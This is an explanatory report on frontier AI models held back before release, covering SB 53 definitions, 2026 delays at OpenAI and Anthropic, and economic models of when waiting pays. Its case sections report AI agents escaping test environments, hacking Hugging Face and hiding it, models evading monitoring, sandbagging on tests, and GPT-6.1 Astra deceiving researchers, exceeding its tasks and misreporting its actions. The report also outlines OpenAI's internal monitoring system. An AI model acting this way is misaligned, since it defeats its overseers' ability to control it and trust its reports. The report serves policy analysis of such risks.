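# Holding back frontier AI models before release: when catastrophic risk justifies delay, and what large and small developers owe

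## What does it mean to hold a model back before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A new model usually goes through training, testing, use inside the company and sometimes access for chosen partners before the public can use it. Holding a model back means stopping or slowing it at one of these steps. Developers mostly do this because they fear the model could help someone cause serious harm or could cause unintended harm, and because they do not yet trust its safeguards.

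A developer can hold a model back at very different steps. It can keep the model from customers while its own engineers use it every day, or it can put off training the model in the first place. The choice of step matters because the dangers differ between steps and a developer can reverse only some steps.

### From training to open weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how the model follows instructions and carries out tasks. At this point, unless the weights are stolen, only the developer's staff can access the model, and the developer can stop the run or delete the result. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, so the security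 of the weights matters even for a model the developer never plans to release.

Lawmakers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

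Before release, developers run capability tests, which are sets of tasks that show whether a model can, say, break into a computer network or give expert help with a biological weapon. Many developers decide beforehand which results, called capability thresholds, would change their plans. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), some treat these thresholds as tripwires that mean "do not release" or "stop development", while others tie each threshold to a stronger set of protections. At this stage, only the company's testers and sometimes outside evaluators have access to the model, and the company can withdraw that access at any time. The test results can mislead, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, which is known as sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global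 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests that still work in that case among the field's priorities.

Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and automated systems use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments for the next model. The most advanced systems often reach this stage well before any customer sees them, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A company can cut off internal access quickly, but it cannot so easily undo what the model has already done. If engineers used the model to help build a successor, that successor still exists after they switch the model off. The risks can also extend outside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that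 over the summer of 2026 models from several leading companies got out of internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task.

The developer may then let selected partners, typically firms or researchers it has vetted, use the model on agreed terms that allow it to end their access. Most people would still call such a model unreleased. Under SB 53, however, a developer "deploys" a model as soon as it lets an outside party use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By that definition, an outside tester's access does not count as deployment, but access for a bank that wants to check its own software probably does.

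Developers most often release a model to the public as a service. Anyone who signs up can use the model, but the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and every request passes through those computers. The developer can therefore block a user, tighten the rules or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back what users have already got from it.

Control over the service also lets the developer add safeguards, which make harmful use of the model or harmful behaviour by it less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters (classifiers) on inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the service. They combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time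 when they have ten attempts.

Some developers go further and publish the weights for download. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. Open weights are the only form of release that nobody can reverse. Users can also remove most of the safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names filtering the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. A model that wasn't trained on dangerous material has less of it to reveal. But a developer has to filter the data before training, long before anyone decides about release.

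### Five kinds of delay

News reports use "pause" and "delay" for at least five different acts.

| Act | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying training | Work on a model that does not exist yet | Use and sale of all existing models |
| Limiting internal use | Some or all use of a trained model by staff and the company's systems | Testing, and work on safeguards |
| Delaying release | Public access, for the time being | Internal use, partner access, training of successors |
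| Cancelling a release | Public access to this version, for good | Internal use, and release of a later version |
| Pausing development as a whole | Training of more capable models, at one company or at all of them | Use of existing models, and safety research |

An announcement on 30 November 2026 involved three of these at once. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports on an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company had moved the pretraining of its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he also wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had held off full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

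The coverage conflated these. Johnson applies the six weeks to the public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions the release in the headline and the training in the text, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, opens with the general release. The six weeks applied to a model whose pretraining had not begun, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think a finished model was being held back for that time.

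Delay and cancellation are also easy to confuse. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* uses neither word and says that the company had "chosen not to release" the model. A delay suggests that the developer will release the same model once the problems are fixed, whereas after a cancellation the public may get a different model or nothing. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, which was a separate decision.

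None of these companies has stopped developing AI, and Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He had set out this idea two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

One tool for pacing is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, and Anthropic will try 14 days on itself. The waiting period restricts only this internal use, so a company could observe it in full and still sell the model to the public from the first day.

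### Catastrophic and existential risk

The harms that might justify holding a model back are larger than those that consumer protection usually deals with. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it, so an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk.

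The size of the harm is not enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

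SB 53 requires both one of the harm figures and one of the behaviours, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a generally useful summary, lists them side by side as if any one were enough. The statute also excludes some cases, including information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. That exclusion reflects the idea, important to every release decision, that only the harm the model adds should count.

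Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. SB 53 does not define it separately, so it puts a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property in the same legal category as the death of everyone alive. The difference matters to the case for delay because people can rebuild after the cyberattack, and developers and governments can learn from it before the next one. Neither would be possible after an existential catastrophe, which is why some people would accept a long wait to avoid even a small chance of one.

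### How a model could cause a catastrophe

Developers test for three main routes to harm on this scale: misuse, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Misuse means a person sets out to do harm and the model makes it easier. Most of the concern is about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case in which criminals of moderate means attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI can collect the targets' email addresses, write the malicious program and compose convincing messages to trick staff into opening it. Every step takes less skill and time, so criminals attempt more attacks and more of them succeed. The reasoning is the same for biological weapons, but far more lives are at stake. A would-be attacker needs expert knowledge to build a working weapon, and a sufficiently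 capable model might supply it. Testers therefore want to know how much further people get with the model than without it.

Loss of control means that a model acts against what its developer or user wants, and they fail to stop or correct it. Because this can happen without a malicious user, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes it as a malfunction, and classes cyber and biological attacks as malicious use. Small versions have already happened. Beaumont reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. These cases were far from catastrophic, but the fear is that a much more capable model could do something similar on a larger scale and deceive the people who are supposed to be watching it. It is very hard to say how likely this is, because there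 is no record of past disasters from which to work out a rate.

AI that speeds up AI research is a less obvious danger, because faster research does not hurt anyone by itself. But if each model helps to build a better one, a process usually called recursive self-improvement, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them or design safeguards. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal in which Amodei put automated research on the list for mandatory testing because it could accelerate cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control.

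ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI. This kind of help comes from internal deployment, so keeping a model from the public does not prevent it.

### The two disputes

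People who agree on all of these definitions still disagree about what a developer should do, starting with whether the chance of a catastrophe justifies a long delay. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and the delays he has announced or proposed run to weeks or a few months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Waiting also has downsides, since patients go without treatments that AI might have helped to find, and a less careful company or an authoritarian state may take the lead.

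The other dispute is about the developer's size. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for large frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Yet the legislators also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. An engineered virus would be just as harmful if a small firm's model had helped to design it. A small firm can answer that its model usually adds little to what stronger models already make possible, and that it cannot afford the testing a much larger firm can. The strength of that answer depends on whether the duty to be careful comes from the model's danger or the developer's resources.

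## Which models have been held back, and why?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or stopped work on some of their most capable models, citing safety. Developers had held models back before, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, but those decisions were mostly about when to release a finished model and who could use it. The newer delays also covered training and internal use. The US government also caused some delays that year. According to a July report in Fortune (2026), export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. In the cases below, the developer made the decision, at least officially.

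### OpenAI's summer slowdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face, where developers share open-source AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026). *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved in the breach. OpenAI says that Astra, the stronger model it was then preparing, was not involved.

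OpenAI responded by cutting back its own research, and gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Straight after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The model often has tools and network access while it learns, which is why OpenAI counted its frontier RL runs among its riskiest work.

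Meanwhile, tests of Astra gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. In OpenAI's safety framework, that level covers models that can break into well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher than the level below, "High". It slowed work on Astra by pausing internal work that did not yet meet new security rules, and let the rest continue.

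Axios broke the story in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* and suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing a model's release over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

In its 18 August statement, OpenAI admitted that the slowdown had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and some runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary,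 they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't do so, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, and that its safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. It based that judgement partly on two sets of tests:

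- When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%.
- OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added bait, in the form of a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests. Astra never did.

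OpenAI also believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July breach. If so, the weakness was in how the company ran models internally, and delaying public release alone would not have fixed it.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The rollout began with businesses, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports, and only a small group of testers got the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. FBC News adds that OpenAI cautioned at the launch that the model sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The model could do this and still get a perfect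 score in the bait test, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another, so one clean result can establish little.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models from about 20 September, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times account that the model fell short of the company's safety standards. According to Cross, whose site is a less established source, OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had problems staying in scope,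 acting only with authorisation and reporting its actions openly.

Honest reporting matters more as a model works for longer on its own. Someone who gives an agent a day's work can't watch every step and relies heavily on the agent's account of what it did. If that account is false, the supervisor may not notice that anything needs correcting. GPT-6.1 Astra's improved ability to work alone would have been a selling point, but it also made the model's faults more dangerous. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date only four weeks earlier, so good behaviour in one version evidently did not guarantee it in the next.

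The rest of OpenAI's business continued. The change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the model, shows that OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, the company added "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product.

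### Anthropic's November delay

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November applied to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's wording, which is clear on this point. The pause in releases and the limits on internal use were separate decisions about other models, and Amodei gave no end date when he described the release pause.

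Amodei's main reasons for delaying the pretraining were to strengthen the security around the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. It makes sense to improve security before the run starts, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them. He also wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. OpenAI's summer pauses, by contrast, followed a real breach and a worrying test result. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic acted earlier and on less evidence of immediate danger, as one would want from a precaution. But the decision is also harder for outsiders to check, because there is no event for them to examine.

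Anthropic also reassigned staff, in addition to changing its schedule. Nolan reports that in recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### The delays side by side

| Model | Kind of delay | Length | Stated reason | Outcome |
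|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Pause in RL training | Two weeks, after the July breach | To secure research environments and widen monitoring | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Future versions of Astra | Hold on OpenAI's largest RL run | Until 28 August | To raise safety and security standards and gather evidence of alignment | Run restarted |
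| GPT-6 Astra | Partial pause in internal work, later release | "Several weeks" | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber capability | Released on 3 September, with limits on the strongest cyber features |
| OpenAI's most advanced models | Pause in training | From about 20 September | Safety problems, by an outside account | Launches of other products continued |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release | Permanent for this version | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | No public release |
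| New Anthropic frontier models | Pause in general release | Until misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the standard needed | Some launches pushed back |
| One Anthropic frontier model | Delay to full internal deployment | Unspecified | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Limited internal use in the meantime |
| Anthropic's next model | Delay to pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | To improve weight security and alignment | A further delay possible in January |

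### Weeks rather than years

The delays lasted weeks in the cases where the companies gave a length. The September pause in training is harder to measure. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks, but this is an outsider's rough estimate.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the top American developers, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months. By that measure, Anthropic risked a noticeable part of any lead it had. Critics instead compare the delay with the time they think safety requires, which makes it look tiny. Lifland estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

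The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would come before the company could no longer control its AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, an estimate he considers optimistic. The total depends on his guess of six generations, but it stays small for any plausible number. He also objects that Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days unless its rivals do too.

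What a company can get done during a delay also matters. A few weeks is enough for engineering jobs such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, installing monitors or retraining a classifier, and staff can check whether they have finished them. Alignment is harder. OpenAI spent part of the summer strengthening its alignment training and still had to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. This is a reason to doubt that a fixed number of weeks will be enough when the problem is the model's own behaviour, though it does not show that a longer summer delay would have saved the model.

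### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the framework that defines the Critical level, ran the evaluations that put Astra at that level, decided which safeguards the level required and concluded that it had them. In August it promised to test the model's capabilities with selected AI safety organisations and with government agencies. But the final judgement it published was its own belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

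Anthropic gives outsiders a closer view. Johnson reports that the company has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models, so they may notice if the promised security work does not happen. But Anthropic still makes the decision in January, and Amodei wrote that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress.

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. According to Axios, Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Its decision to delay pretraining nine months later was therefore a new voluntary choice, which it could reverse just as easily.

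Self-assessment still has some value. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes decide against releasing its own model, even weeks before launch. But the public mostly learns of delays that companies choose to announce. If another model had similar faults and its developer judged them acceptable, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong. No one can therefore tell from a list of announced delays how often developers should have waited but did not.

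### Telling a safety delay from any other delay

A model can be delayed because training takes longer than planned, chips are needed elsewhere or the model turns out worse than its developer hoped. The developer then has an incentive to call the delay a safety measure. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether this might be happening at Anthropic. The company could have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for their later training, in which case a gap before the next pretraining run would be normal.

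Outsiders can't easily rule that out, because companies seldom announce in advance when a pretraining run will start, so there is no earlier public date to compare with the new one. Jacob Young replies on the same page that someone inside would probably blow the whistle on a false claim this public. That seems fair, and the embedded evaluators make discovery somewhat more likely. RogerDearnaley also points to the transfer of researchers, which is probably better evidence, because moving more than 100 people away from building models sets a company back whatever its training schedule was.

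A company may also have less choice than it appears to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, but says that at other times circumstances force it to act in ways that are not obvious. Officials had already interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models that year, and a company that expects further interruptions may prefer to decide for itself when and how to slow down.

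OpenAI's commercial and safety reasons overlapped. The company limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a handful of partners, which kept those capabilities away from attackers. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Restricted access can therefore be both a safeguard and a way to attract valuable customers, so it is hard to tell from the policy which motive mattered more.

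GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing safety delay of the group, because OpenAI gave up a product that the public expected within weeks and described embarrassing faults in it. But a purely commercial company might have cancelled it too, since businesses would not want an agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work handling their email or accounts. A clearer test would be a model that customers would want to buy but that is dangerous mainly to other people, such as one that follows every instruction, including a criminal's. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that description in August, and OpenAI held it back for less than a month.

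Anthropic's share price rose after it announced the delay. The company had joined the Nasdaq less than two weeks before, and Nolan reports that its shares gained roughly 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. Investors may have thought six weeks would cost little, or taken the caution as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts thought overblown. Because the shares were newly listed and the two pieces of news came so close together, nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

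## When does a possible catastrophe justify waiting?

Delaying a model's release loses the developer sales and postpones any benefits to customers and others, but it may make a catastrophe less likely. A simple formula shows when delay is worthwhile, and most arguments for and against delay are about which values to put into it.

### A test for waiting

Waiting *t* months pays if

(*p* − *q*)(1 − *s*)*L* > *Bt*

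Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases the model now, and *q* is the chance if it releases it after the wait. A rival may release something just as dangerous, and *s* is the share of the avoided risk that arrives anyway as a result. *L* is the loss from the catastrophe in money, and *B* is the benefit that people miss each month. The left side is the expected loss that the wait prevents, and the right side is what the wait costs.

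Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if released today, and that more safety work would halve this to 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that rivals add back half of the avoided risk, and that each month of delay costs $10 billion. Waiting would lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $2.5 billion, which is less than the cost of one month of delay. If it would cost $1,000 trillion, the reduction is worth $250 billion, enough to cover 25 months.

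*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a life at about $10 million, a typical American figure. At that value, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be a loss of $80,000 trillion.

| Loss | Equivalent in deaths | Value of the wait | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 million | $2.5 billion | About a week |
| $1,000 trillion | 100 million | $250 billion | 25 months |
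| $80,000 trillion | 8 billion | $20 trillion | 2,000 months, or 167 years |

The last row is not a recommendation, since a formula this simple is a poor guide to the next 167 years. But it does explain why people who agree on the arithmetic can want such different delays, depending on whether they are picturing extinction or a bad cyberattack. At $1 billion, the point at which SB 53 starts to count property damage as catastrophic, the same reduction would justify a delay of about one minute.

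A high risk justifies waiting only if the risk will be lower afterwards. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and will still be 50% next year, waiting a year prevents nothing. The developer might have an excellent reason to abandon the model, but that is a separate decision, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The probabilities are also guesses. If the wait lowered the risk by 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the 25 months would shrink to about a week, and nobody can show which number is closer to the truth. Published estimates of the overall danger differ widely. AI experts surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, while the AI Futures Project uses 75% as an example of the chance of losing control if development proceeds at full speed. A developer needs to know the risk from releasing one particular model, which neither number measures.

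### Irreversible harm and the value of learning

Delaying a release can lower the risk even if nobody makes the model safer. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and that two more months of testing would reveal half of such flaws. If the developer canceled the release whenever tests found one, the risk would fall by half. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." OpenAI benefited in this way when internal tests led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

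Waiting has option value because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back weights that people have downloaded. If a release were fully reversible, the developer could offer the model immediately and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so waiting to learn more would gain little. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for open weights than for a service that the developer controls. Waiting for test results has option value only if the developer is willing to change its release plans in response to them.

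Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) build a policy on this idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to allow public release or have the developer withdraw the system.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how slowly an economy should adopt a risky technology. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. The new one may prove disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, expand slowly, and speed up once the danger looks small.

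Acemoglu and Lensman give an illustrative example that starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average arrival time of 20 years, and assumes that half of the affected sectors could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption is slower with faster growth because, in the model, a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when growth will be fast for a long time afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman call this the precautionary channel. They also find that private firms adopt too early, because firms bear only part of the damage they may cause.

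The 40- and 60-year figures depend on the model's assumption that people learn by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. After 20 years without one, the 20% chance would have fallen only to about 8%, and after six weeks it would have hardly changed. Developers can learn much faster if they run good tests. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might in practice teach people more, or add to the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

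Nobody knows in advance how quickly people will learn about a technology's dangers. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard cap on experiments. The cap limits the damage even if people learn late.

### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle applies to threats that science cannot yet measure. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology. The developer of a frontier model would then have to show that it was safe, rather than regulators having to show that it was dangerous.

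The precautionary principle suits AI in one respect, because it doesn't require a reliable value for *p*. Developers could get solid statistics on AI catastrophes only after catastrophes had happened. The Rio version is also fairly modest, since it requires measures to be cost-effective and so still involves some weighing of costs.

Critics mostly attack the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions have dangers of their own. For example, holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws could keep it from criminals, but it could also leave hospitals with flaws they would otherwise have fixed. A rule against taking any risk, even an unproven one, would forbid both releasing the model and delaying it. Sunstein still supports a narrower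 principle for catastrophic risks, including those whose probability nobody can estimate.

Another objection is that the law can deal with harm afterwards, but the threat of later punishment becomes less able to replace caution before release as the possible loss grows. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes, often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand, because it lets society learn what the harm is before acting. That is a good argument for harms a company can pay for. However, no company could pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after an extinction there would be no courts to enforce liability.

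### Growth against extinction

Jones weighs faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. In his basic model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but also adds a fixed risk of extinction each year. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and society should stop at once. The decision depends on a difference in risk that no expert could reliably detect, and Jones says he made up both figures.

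How long to keep using the AI depends on how much people still gain from extra money once they are rich. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a certain level however much money people have, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

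Jones then looks at a single gamble, in which all the extinction risk comes when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and people live twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because it adds so little to lives that are already comfortable. Longer lives justify much more risk, because an extra century of life is measured in the same units as the lives at stake and doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Anyone who expects AI to deliver mainly wealth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

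These limits determine whether to use the AI at all, but don't determine how long to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can before applying his limits. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. After a code error was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing.

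### Future generations and people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known arguments on both sides of that question. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that people who want the greatest total well-being should put safety before speed. Advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. But the loss from delay is small compared with the loss from extinction. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 would save, on average, a million years of it.

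Counting future generations in this way makes *L* so large that *B* hardly matters, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether waiting lowers or raises the risk. If a delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, *q* could be higher than *p*, and concern for future generations would count against waiting. People who care most about the long-term future can therefore disagree strongly about a particular pause.

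In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Unless medicine improves enormously, all of them will die, most from ageing or disease. He therefore compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, where refusing the operation is also dangerous. In many of his models, it is worth accepting a high chance of catastrophe, and giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for superintelligence even earlier.

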